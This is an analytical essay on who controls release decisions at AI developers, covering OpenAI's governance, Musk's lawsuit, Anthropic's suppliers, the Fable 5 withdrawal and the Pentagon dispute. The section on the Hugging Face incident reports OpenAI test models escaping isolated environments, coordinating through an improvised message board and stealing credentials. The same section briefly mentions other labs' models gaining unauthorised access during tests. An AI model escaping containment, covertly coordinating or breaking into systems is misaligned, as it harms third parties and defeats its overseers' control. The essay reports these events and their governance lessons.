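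Outsiders can still see very little. When Not For Private Gain checked twenty conditions in September 2026, it rated five as met and eight as only presumably met, because much of the evidence was private. It rated three as potentially broken, including the mission-only rule and the duty to give the nonprofit enough resources. These critics opposed the restructuring, but they gave OpenAI credit where they could, and their uncertainty seems fair.

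The attorneys general also have other interests to consider. California's memorandum mentions the thousands of jobs and the tax revenue that OpenAI brings to the state, and OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters there. Those benefits might make an official hesitate to halt the company's most profitable product. Still, both offices made OpenAI change its plans in 2025, and California later confirmed to Bracy's coalition that it was investigating the company.

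OpenAI has filed its first papers for a stock market listing, which will test the agreements again. Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights will survive the listing. Bracy's coalition wants US regulators to make OpenAI explain these powers to investors before they buy. New shareholders would then have less reason to complain if the committee stopped a release, because they would have known about that power when they bought their shares.

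### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, tried to enforce the mission as a donor. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He accused them of breaching a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a money-making business, and of unjustly enriching themselves. Brockman revealed during the trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach.

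Musk wanted Altman off the board, an end to the for-profit structure, and damages paid to charity. The sum he sought was $150 billion according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, and $134 billion according to The Decoder (2026). If he had won everything, the court would have undone the arrangement under which investors put in their money.

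OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk's donations came with no conditions. It also argued that he sued because he could not control the company himself. Musk owned a competitor, xAI, so he had commercial reasons to want OpenAI weakened, whether or not his complaint was sound.

In January 2026 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in Oakland, refused to dismiss the case, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reported. After a three-week trial and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found on May 18 that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for his claims. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims the same day, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The claim against Microsoft also failed.

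The jury answered only the questions about timing. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Musk's early exchanges with Altman and Brockman had created a charitable trust, whether the two men had breached it, or whether they had enriched themselves unjustly. OpenAI won the case without a finding that it had kept its promises, and the court left open whether an attorney general could succeed with a similar complaint.

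A deadline of this kind is a problem for anyone worried about mission drift, because OpenAI changed in steps. A donor who objected to the first step might have seemed unreasonable, since the 2019 company still capped returns and was managed by the nonprofit, but waiting until the change was obvious could mean missing the deadline. This makes the attorneys general more important, because they can review each new structure before it takes effect.

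Musk called the verdict "a calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that the appeal would be hard to win because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. In July, Musk won an order that could lead to a hearing of separate antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft (Swift and Wilts, 2026, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*). Those claims concern competition, so a ruling on them would not settle what OpenAI owed its donors. If Musk won his appeal, the charity claims would probably return to the trial court, which has yet to rule on their substance.

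## Pressure from suppliers, staff and competitors

An AI developer's suppliers can withhold chips, its staff can leave, and its customers can go to a rival. These groups may therefore influence a release without having a vote, as resource dependence theory predicts. Charters and court rulings determine who may appoint a director or halt a release, but they cannot guarantee the developer chips, staff or customers.

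### Suppliers that are also lenders

Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations in November 2026, mostly for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Some of these obligations are conditional or can be terminated, and *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts their value at $213.8 billion.

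Anthropic's firmest obligations are minimum purchases. It must spend at least $114.5 billion with Google by July 2033, $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by May 2033, even if it doesn't use the computing capacity (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). It can end a contract early only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach.

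*Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that all three suppliers also own shares in Anthropic, sell its Claude models to their own cloud customers and offer competing models. They therefore have mixed interests in any particular release. If Anthropic held back a model for six months, Google would lose some sales fees and its Anthropic shares might fall in value, but customers might switch to Google's own model, Gemini. Google would also still receive the minimum payments for compute. Such payments make a supplier care less about a release but increase the developer's need for revenue, so they can put pressure on Anthropic even if Google wants nothing from it.

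Anthropic can probably bear much of this pressure for now. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion of what it raised in November, on top of the $131 billion it already had. Even if sales stopped completely, these sums would cover the first year's commitments and roughly another year and a half at the average rate to 2030 (ignoring salaries and other costs), so postponing one model would not bankrupt the company. Dario Amodei has also said that Anthropic plans its compute purchases around a forecast of unusually low growth, which leaves it some room to be cautious as well as to absorb bad luck.

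A long halt would be much harder to afford. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many customers can cut back or leave at short notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

Some suppliers have promised further money if Anthropic or its partners reach certain targets:

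- **Google** agreed in March 2026 to provide up to $20 billion, subject to conditions that include revenue targets. It bought $10 billion of shares alongside the listing, which reduced the remaining amount to $10 billion.
- **Amazon** offered up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as compute capacity reaches agreed milestones.
- **AMD**, a chipmaker, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic receives and installs its chips. It paid half of this at the listing.

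Only Google's condition directly rewards sales, and the $10 billion still subject to it is less than a tenth of what Anthropic raised in November. Amazon's milestones may put no pressure on Anthropic. Zinner describes them as milestones Anthropic must meet, but Cape Fear Advisors write in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Amazon has to deliver the capacity.

Broadcom has stronger rights. It leases equipment to Anthropic, offered the $42 billion of credit for the rent, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November. Rijo reports that the interest rate on new loans would rise from 9 to 13 per cent during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". On $10 billion of rent, the higher rate would cost another $400 million in the first year.

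Some defaults could also make much of the rent due immediately and limit Anthropic's use of the loans to pay it, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Anthropic might therefore be unable to use the credit when it needed it. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that Broadcom's several roles create "potential conflicts of interest".

More creditors are joining this arrangement. Broadcom's *Landmark $63 Billion Financing* (2026) describes a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips with money from banks and the investment firm Blackstone, then lease them to Anthropic. Google has guaranteed leases on data centres in Kentucky for Anthropic. *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that such a guarantee can also give the guarantor rights to the capacity, so if Anthropic ran out of money, its computers might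 end up with a competitor.

These rights concern payment and capacity, and none of the reported terms lets a supplier order a release, though Anthropic blacked out large parts of the contracts. Zinner notes that the existence of these rights does not show that anyone has used them to pressure the company.

A supplier's right to cancel a contract could matter more than its right to payment. SpaceXAI, which competes with Anthropic, is due to supply it with about $3.1 billion of capacity a month. From early 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors point out that the contract could be cancelled before replacement capacity is ready. A threat to cancel would be expensive for SpaceXAI to carry out, because it would lose a very large customer, but Anthropic has little capacity to spare. The technology analyst Nick Patience cites a November survey in which 62 per cent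 of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous month.

Anthropic is protected mainly by running Claude on four kinds of chips and being able to move work among them. Patience thinks this helps but warns that the large cloud companies still have considerable say over Anthropic's costs. Their influence could affect its prices or how many customers it can serve, without determining whether a model is safe enough to sell.

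### Five days at OpenAI

A lab's staff may be harder to replace than its chips. OpenAI's board learned this in November 2023, when it had full formal control of the company and investors had no vote on its decisions.

On Friday, November 17, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Greg Brockman, whom the board had removed as its chair, resigned the same day.

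OpenAI had been preparing to let employees sell some of their shares to investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital. The price valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. An employee who had expected to sell shares for $2 million might now have no buyer.

Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return, but the board appointed a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, on Sunday. Hours later, Satya Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. On Monday, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. The signatories said Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, a director who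 had voted to dismiss Altman.

OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman's return late on Tuesday, November 21. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

Microsoft's job offer to OpenAI's staff was credible partly because of its earlier contracts. It already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it, so the staff could have continued much of their work there. An investor with only a right to payments could not have offered them the same opportunity. Microsoft therefore helped defeat the board without using any voting or veto rights.

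*Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes the reversal to both an employee revolt and "huge pressure from investors". The order of events suggests the revolt mattered more, since the board resisted the investors until the employees threatened to leave. But the investors' money also gave employees a reason to revolt, because the share sale depended on the company surviving.

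Employees also had motives other than money. Many were loyal to Altman, and the directors made it hard for other staff to support the board by giving little explanation for the dismissal and appointing two interim chief executives in three days. Employees who cared about OpenAI's mission could reasonably have signed to prevent the organisation from collapsing and its staff moving to Microsoft. Since nearly everyone signed, the signatures do not show whether employees with large shareholdings were more willing to sign than the rest.

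The dispute is also weaker evidence about release decisions than it might seem. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. Employees would probably react less strongly to a delayed model than to the possible end of the company. If a delay reduced OpenAI's value by 5 per cent, the employee with $2 million of shares would lose $100,000, which may not be worth resigning over. Staff might even support the board if it gave good reasons for the delay. Still, directors who remember 2023 may avoid any decision that could start another revolt.

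### Investors who have not bought yet

A developer that expects to raise more money has to consider prospective investors. Public companies also report results every quarter, so investors soon notice if a delayed model has hurt sales. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

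A lower share price would not by itself threaten the founders' control of Anthropic. To raise another $50 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the company would have to sell new shares worth about 3 per cent of that valuation. At half the valuation, the figure would be nearly 7 per cent. Neither sale would reduce the founders' majority of the general vote.

The share price matters more to employees, who are paid partly in shares. If it fell sharply, a rival could offer them more valuable stock, and Anthropic might have to offer them cash or more shares to keep them. Stock market pressure could therefore affect a release decision through the staff, even if public shareholders never won a vote.

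Expectations may also change what a company is willing to say. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's prospectus played down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety, making Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. This is one reader's interpretation, and lawyers make most prospectuses sound alike. But if new shareholders believe safety will cost them little, they have more reason to feel misled when it turns out to be expensive.

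### Competition and Anthropic's safety policy

A cautious developer can lose revenue to competitors even if its investors and suppliers ask for nothing. In case A of the earlier example, Fernhill could hold its model back and still repay Corrigan. But if a rival releases a similar model to everybody, some of Fernhill's vetted customers might buy it instead. If that cuts Fernhill's revenue from $110 million to $70 million, the lab is in case B, where Corrigan would want control over the release. So competition can put pressure on the developer directly and give its investors more reason to demand control.

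Anthropic tried to set limits that competition could not move in its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the company was worth about $4 billion when it published the policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards for more capable models, and Anthropic wrote that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fell behind. A critic of the company said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses sailing past the sirens.

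On February 24, 2026, Anthropic loosened its safety policy, dropping its promise to pause development on its own whenever safeguards fell behind. The revised policy separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic said it would still delay development if it believed that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular reports on the risks of its models and a public plan for its safety work.

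Anthropic gave several reasons:

- **Uncertain tests.** Evaluations often could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous enough to require stricter safeguards.
- **Slow governments.** Anthropic had hoped that its policy would encourage regulation, but politicians had become more interested in competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** Protecting a model against the most capable state-backed thieves, for example, might require government help.

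The company also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were moving ahead so quickly.

The obvious criticism is that the old promise was valuable because it did not depend on competitors. Anthropic had serious rivals in 2023 too, so it could have foreseen that it would lose customers if it paused. Chris Painter of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, warned that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually, with no single moment that would alert people to it.

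It is hard to tell how much commercial motives influenced the change. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, so it had much more to lose from a pause than in 2023. But its stated argument does not rely on profit, since a lab funded by donations could also think that stopping alone would leave the most powerful models to less careful people. Both motives lead to the same policy, because Anthropic would lose fewer customers if every competitor paused too, and a joint pause would reduce the danger more than pausing alone.

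Anthropic has kept to this position since. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that in June, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and the agreement could be enforced. Mowshowitz finds the same position in the October prospectus. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, which would be another reason not to slow down alone.

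The board could make the February revision without a vote from any funder. Earlier versions of the policy already let the board change it after consulting the trust, which did not yet have its majority of directors. The revision is good evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment, and possible evidence of mission drift, but it does not show that investors took control.

### How regulators judged these partnerships

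Competition regulators have also asked whether a large technology company can gain power over a developer without buying it. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They had used the agency's power to demand internal information from all five companies.

The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained shares in the developers, a portion of their revenue, and various rights to consultation, some control and exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services, and the partners received sensitive technical and business information. The staff warned that these terms could make it harder for developers to change suppliers and for other companies to obtain compute and skilled workers.

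The report was a study, so it did not apply a legal test for control or accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. Two of the five commissioners objected to its section on possible future harms. The report found that investors without ordinary votes had negotiated some formal rights over developers, but it did not find that any investor had decided when to release a model.

By law, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority can review a partnership as a merger if the businesses are large enough in the UK and one company gains material influence over another or moves to a higher level of control. The authority considered whether Microsoft had moved to a higher level of control. Influence can come from shares, board seats or other arrangements, including commercial dependence.

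| Partnership | Date of decision | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | The businesses did not meet the UK size tests, so the regulator did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had held material influence since 2019 but had not gained de facto control |

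None of the three partnerships faced a full merger investigation, but only the Google decision found that the funder lacked material influence. The Amazon decision left that question open. Microsoft avoided further investigation because its influence had not risen to the next level of influence defined in law.

The Google decision may also be out of date. Since November 2024, Google has invested much more in Anthropic and secured at least $114.5 billion of compute purchases. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that uses Google's chips and will be delivered from 2028 to 2031, though Google is only one of the suppliers. Google's shares in Anthropic still carry no general vote, but a regulator assessing commercial dependence would now have much more to examine.

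### Control beyond ownership

In the Common Wealth paper that called OpenAI a Microsoft satellite, Cecilia Rikap, an economist at University College London, argues more broadly that a company can direct production and take much of the profit without owning the businesses that do the work. In a restaurant franchise, for example, the brand's owner sets the rules and collects a share of sales, while somebody else owns the restaurant.

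Rikap thinks the large cloud companies have similar power over AI. By her figures, Google, Microsoft and Amazon supplied two thirds of the $27 billion that AI start-ups raised in 2023. Investing gives them early access to knowledge and a chance to influence research. Much of their money returns to them because start-ups have to rent computers from them. Once a start-up has built its products on one company's cloud, it is difficult to leave.

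The regulators' findings support much of Rikap's description of how this influence works, including her point that looking only at share ownership misses a lot. FTC staff found consultation rights, spending commitments and access to sensitive information, none of which requires a majority of the shares. The UK regulator agreed that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy without being able to appoint a director.

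Rikap's claim that OpenAI was Microsoft's satellite goes further than this evidence supports. The UK regulator found that OpenAI had acted against Microsoft's interests on several occasions, and by April 2026 OpenAI had negotiated an end to exclusivity. Rikap also says that Microsoft owned 49 per cent of OpenAI. That figure resembles Microsoft's reported share of OpenAI's financial returns, which was only an economic right.

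In her most relevant example, she says Microsoft pushed OpenAI to stop developing more advanced language models and build an application, ChatGPT, using an existing one. If so, a funder helped determine what OpenAI released in November 2022. But OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4 that August, and it released the model the following March. So even if Microsoft encouraged the launch of ChatGPT, it did not stop OpenAI from developing a more advanced model.

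The franchise comparison also fits the largest developers poorly. A restaurant cannot take the brand to another franchisor, but OpenAI and Anthropic own their models and can run them on several companies' computers. Rikap recognises that large customers have alternatives that start-ups lack. A small lab that depends on one cloud company's credits fits her description better, and it may have much less freedom than Anthropic.

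Rikap could reply that a developer gains little independence by moving from Microsoft to Amazon, because the same few companies still own most of the computers. The UK merger decisions and OpenAI's new contracts don't address this, since they concern a developer's relationship with one partner at a time. Anthropic owes at least $269 billion to three suppliers, which supports her point about dependence. But the suppliers would control release only if they wanted the same decision and were willing to withhold compute to get it. They compete with one another, so a release that one wants may take customers from another.

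## Who decided on release and use, and against whose interest

When a developer holds back a model, it may be resisting its funders or doing what they would have wanted anyway. The decision is evidence of independence only if a funder stood to lose by it, and it is stronger evidence if the loss was large and the funder could retaliate.

By this test, outsiders could learn nothing about Corrigan's power from Fernhill's restraint in case A of the earlier example, because Corrigan would get its money back anyway. In case B Corrigan would lose $30 million, so if Fernhill held back over Corrigan's objections, that would be good evidence that the lab was in control.

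Real cases are harder to judge because funders rarely publish what they want. A developer that gives in privately may leave no trace, so the known cases probably make developers look more independent than they are. The size of the loss the developer expected also matters, since a decision that later benefited the developer may have looked like a large loss at the time.

### Early cases

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text, but published only a small version. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and produce spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

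OpenAI had no product to sell, and Microsoft did not invest until July. Even then, Microsoft had little to lose by waiting a few months for a model that OpenAI meant to give away. The staged release showed that OpenAI was willing to be cautious, but not whether it would be cautious against a funder's wishes.

Anthropic gave up more in 2022, when it trained the first version of Claude in the spring and used it for safety research instead of selling it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March, explaining that the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed. Anthropic's investors may have missed an early lead in a very large market, but hardly anyone knew in mid-2022 how large that market would be, and it is unclear whether any investor pressed for an earlier release.

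In late 2022 Microsoft, a funder of OpenAI, decided on its own to use GPT-4 before OpenAI had released it. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early form of the model in a version of its Bing search engine in India, without waiting for approval from the two companies' joint safety board, which reviewed such uses. Microsoft at first denied that the test used GPT-4 but later confirmed it.

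The test was small, and it is unclear from public accounts whether the contracts allowed it. But it is a rare example of a funder giving users access to a developer's unreleased model before the agreed safety review. OpenAI could not prevent this by being cautious about its own products, because Microsoft had its own access to the technology.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too dangerous to release broadly. The model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks without human help. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic first gave the model to 12 American technology and financial companies so that they could repair their systems before criminals had similar tools. About 40 more software companies received it later.

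The decision belonged to Anthropic's management and board. The trustees gave advice, but it is unclear whether this changed anything.

Anthropic's investors lost whatever wider sales would have earned. But two of them, Amazon and Microsoft, were in the first group of 12, so they could use a model that most of their competitors could not. The lost sales may also have been smaller than they seem, because Anthropic was already short of compute for its existing customers. Particle News reported that customer demand had strained its supply.

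On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It was based on a Mythos model but had safeguards meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. A less restricted version, Mythos 5, remained limited to selected users. Anthropic had just filed confidentially to list its shares. It may have timed the release because a successful new product would help the listing, or it may have needed the two months since April to build the safeguards.

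### How Fable 5 came off the market

Fable 5 was on sale for less than a week. Amazon researchers found a way around its safeguards (a "jailbreak") that they said gave users information useful for a cyberattack. Amazon told Anthropic, and on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to speak to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

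On June 12 officials spent hours trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The Commerce Department then imposed export controls that required government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone that night.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could provide similar help. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions network defenders need to ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided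 the order by pausing access.

Most of Anthropic's investors stood to gain if Fable 5 stayed on sale, so by refusing, the company was defending their interests as well as its own judgement. Its refusal is therefore not evidence that it is independent of its investors, whoever was right about the danger.

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic but also competed with it. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other labs. It is unclear whether he expected his remarks to lead to export controls.

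Amazon therefore helped get a model withdrawn even though it had no vote at Anthropic. But it did not need to be an investor to do this. Its influence came from its own research and its access to senior officials, and the other companies that called had at least that access.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company promised to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that it would also work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score the severity of jailbreaks. This gives three of Anthropic's investors a role in writing a standard that others may use to judge its models. As large cloud companies, they would have had a claim to that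 role anyway, and the standard would also apply to their own models.

An administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government first. If that practice lasts, the government, which owns no shares in Anthropic, will have more direct power over the company's releases than any investor. Investors also have to account for that power when they value AI companies. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might now hesitate to ship its next model, since a similar order could cost it billions in revenue.

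### OpenAI's safety committee and the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee formally requested two delays, which may be the best evidence that somebody at OpenAI can put safety before sales, because a delay costs investors money, at least for a while. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that Kolter, the committee's chair, also testified that its requests for more information had delayed models on many other occasions, and that it had met no pushback.

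However, the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that the delays were too short to cost the company much. A two-day wait for a missing test result would cost far less than a three-month wait while a competitor took OpenAI's customers.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in what Not For Private Gain calls the "most significant test yet" of OpenAI's governance. The models were taking internal tests of their hacking skills in what should have been isolated environments. About 1,200 AI agents found a way to communicate with one another, and some 700 took part in the attack, stealing credentials and copying private code.

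In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to a research model it used only internally. It says the models involved were running with reduced safeguards and got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. Its agents had been using an improvised message board since May 12. On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not need to stop. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later. It realised that its own models were responsible for the attack only after Hugging Face disclosed it. In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had missed warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

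It is not publicly known whether the committee heard about these problems before the attack. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation. The committee's power to halt a release would not have helped by itself, because OpenAI was not releasing the model. The committee would have had to use its wider right to approve actions on safety and security, which it could do only if somebody told it about the tests.

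Not For Private Gain argues that the incident casts doubt on whether OpenAI's directors consider only the mission in safety decisions, as their rules require. The known facts fit carelessness at least as well as greed. Stopping the tests would have slowed development, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to continue, but no published evidence shows that an investor asked it to. A lab funded by donations could have made the same mistakes. Anthropic's and Meta's models have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests.

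OpenAI's response did delay some of its work. In August it announced changes to its safety practices, partly because an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached what OpenAI calls a "critical" level of hacking ability (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It paused some of Astra's training and testing, and restarted its largest training run on August 28.

OpenAI had said that it would update its main safety policy before any model reached the critical level. Not For Private Gain points out that it had not done so when Astra reached that level, so OpenAI had to devise safeguards as it went along. Those safeguards may still be good, but a policy written with a finished model waiting is more exposed to commercial pressure than one written in advance, because everyone can see what the company would lose under a strict rule. By November OpenAI had released Astra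 and an updated version of it.

### A postponed listing

Revell (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* that Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public that year because it wanted to put safety and alignment first. Investors who had hoped to sell their shares on the stock market would have to wait. Amazon's $35 billion, which was conditional on either a listing or a technological milestone, would also be delayed unless OpenAI reached the milestone.

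Postponing the listing therefore had a downside, and it may have spared OpenAI some pressure from public shareholders. But it was not a release decision, and OpenAI did not give up any product. OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to wait. It had disclosed the Hugging Face breach less than two months earlier and would have had to explain it to buyers, who might have offered less for the shares. It could also still raise money privately, as it did in November.

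### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

The largest public dispute over a use policy has been between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. The Department was a customer, with a $200 million contract signed in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It was also part of a government that could do much more than cancel the contract. Because the Department was not an investor, the dispute tests whether Anthropic could resist a powerful buyer, and only indirectly whether it could resist its funders.

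Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still barred customers from using Claude in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Department's secretary, ordered that its AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on February 24 Hegseth gave Dario Amodei three days to accept such a term, and that Anthropic refused on February 26.

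The Department said it had no interest in either use. Its spokesman said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the military did not want autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed less about what the military should do with Claude than about who should decide. The Department wanted the law to be the only limit, while Anthropic wanted its own limits to apply even if the law, or the government's reading of it, changed.

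Officials also worried that Anthropic might interfere with military operations. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and a senior official took this as a sign that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding.

President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a "supply chain risk", and three days later the Defense Department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other models by October.

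#### What the refusal put at risk

The $200 million contract was small for Anthropic, roughly 1.4 per cent of a year's sales at February's rate of about $14 billion a year. The designation was potentially much more expensive. Anthropic said Hegseth had implied that companies doing business with the military could not do business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, and Anthropic could hardly train or run its models without their computers.

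The Department's formal letter turned out to be much narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the Department. But Anthropic had refused before it could know how far the government would go, so its investors risked a much larger loss than they suffered.

Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, while the dispute was still in court, and secured more computing capacity from Amazon, Google and Broadcom. Some investors and cloud partners may have privately urged Amodei to settle, but they kept supplying money and compute after he refused.

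This is the best public evidence that a commercially funded developer can keep a use policy when its funders could lose a lot of money. It also fits resource dependence theory. Anthropic could easily replace the Department's business, so the Department had little power over it as a customer and had to rely on its government powers. A start-up that earned half its revenue from the military would have found it much harder to refuse.

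#### The courts

The Department relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the designation under one of these laws was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude if it disliked Anthropic's terms, but barred it from punishing the company more widely (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

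The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. It held that a company could be a supply chain risk without any bad motive. The law covered the risk that someone might manipulate a product to deny its function, and Anthropic could do that by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority thought this was not enough, because the Department would need new versions of Claude and Anthropic would decide how each one behaved.

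That reasoning applies to any customer that depends on updates. A developer can influence how people use its models long after signing a contract by changing what the next version does. Microsoft had some protection from this because its contract gave it rights to OpenAI's technology, but most customers only have access to a service.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not a supplier's open enforcement of its own terms. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same designation. OpenAI also has a Pentagon contract, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to say whether the safety committee reviewed the terms.

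On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had apparently not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse wrote that it would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Until a court decides otherwise, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work its contractors do for it.

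### Whether caution was good business

A sceptic could say that Anthropic sacrificed little by its restraint. On February 28, the day after the deadline for accepting the Pentagon's terms, Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store, ahead of ChatGPT. Lightsource reported that the dispute had helped the company's brand with consumers. By the beginning of June, Anthropic's annualized revenue was $47 billion, more than three times the February figure.

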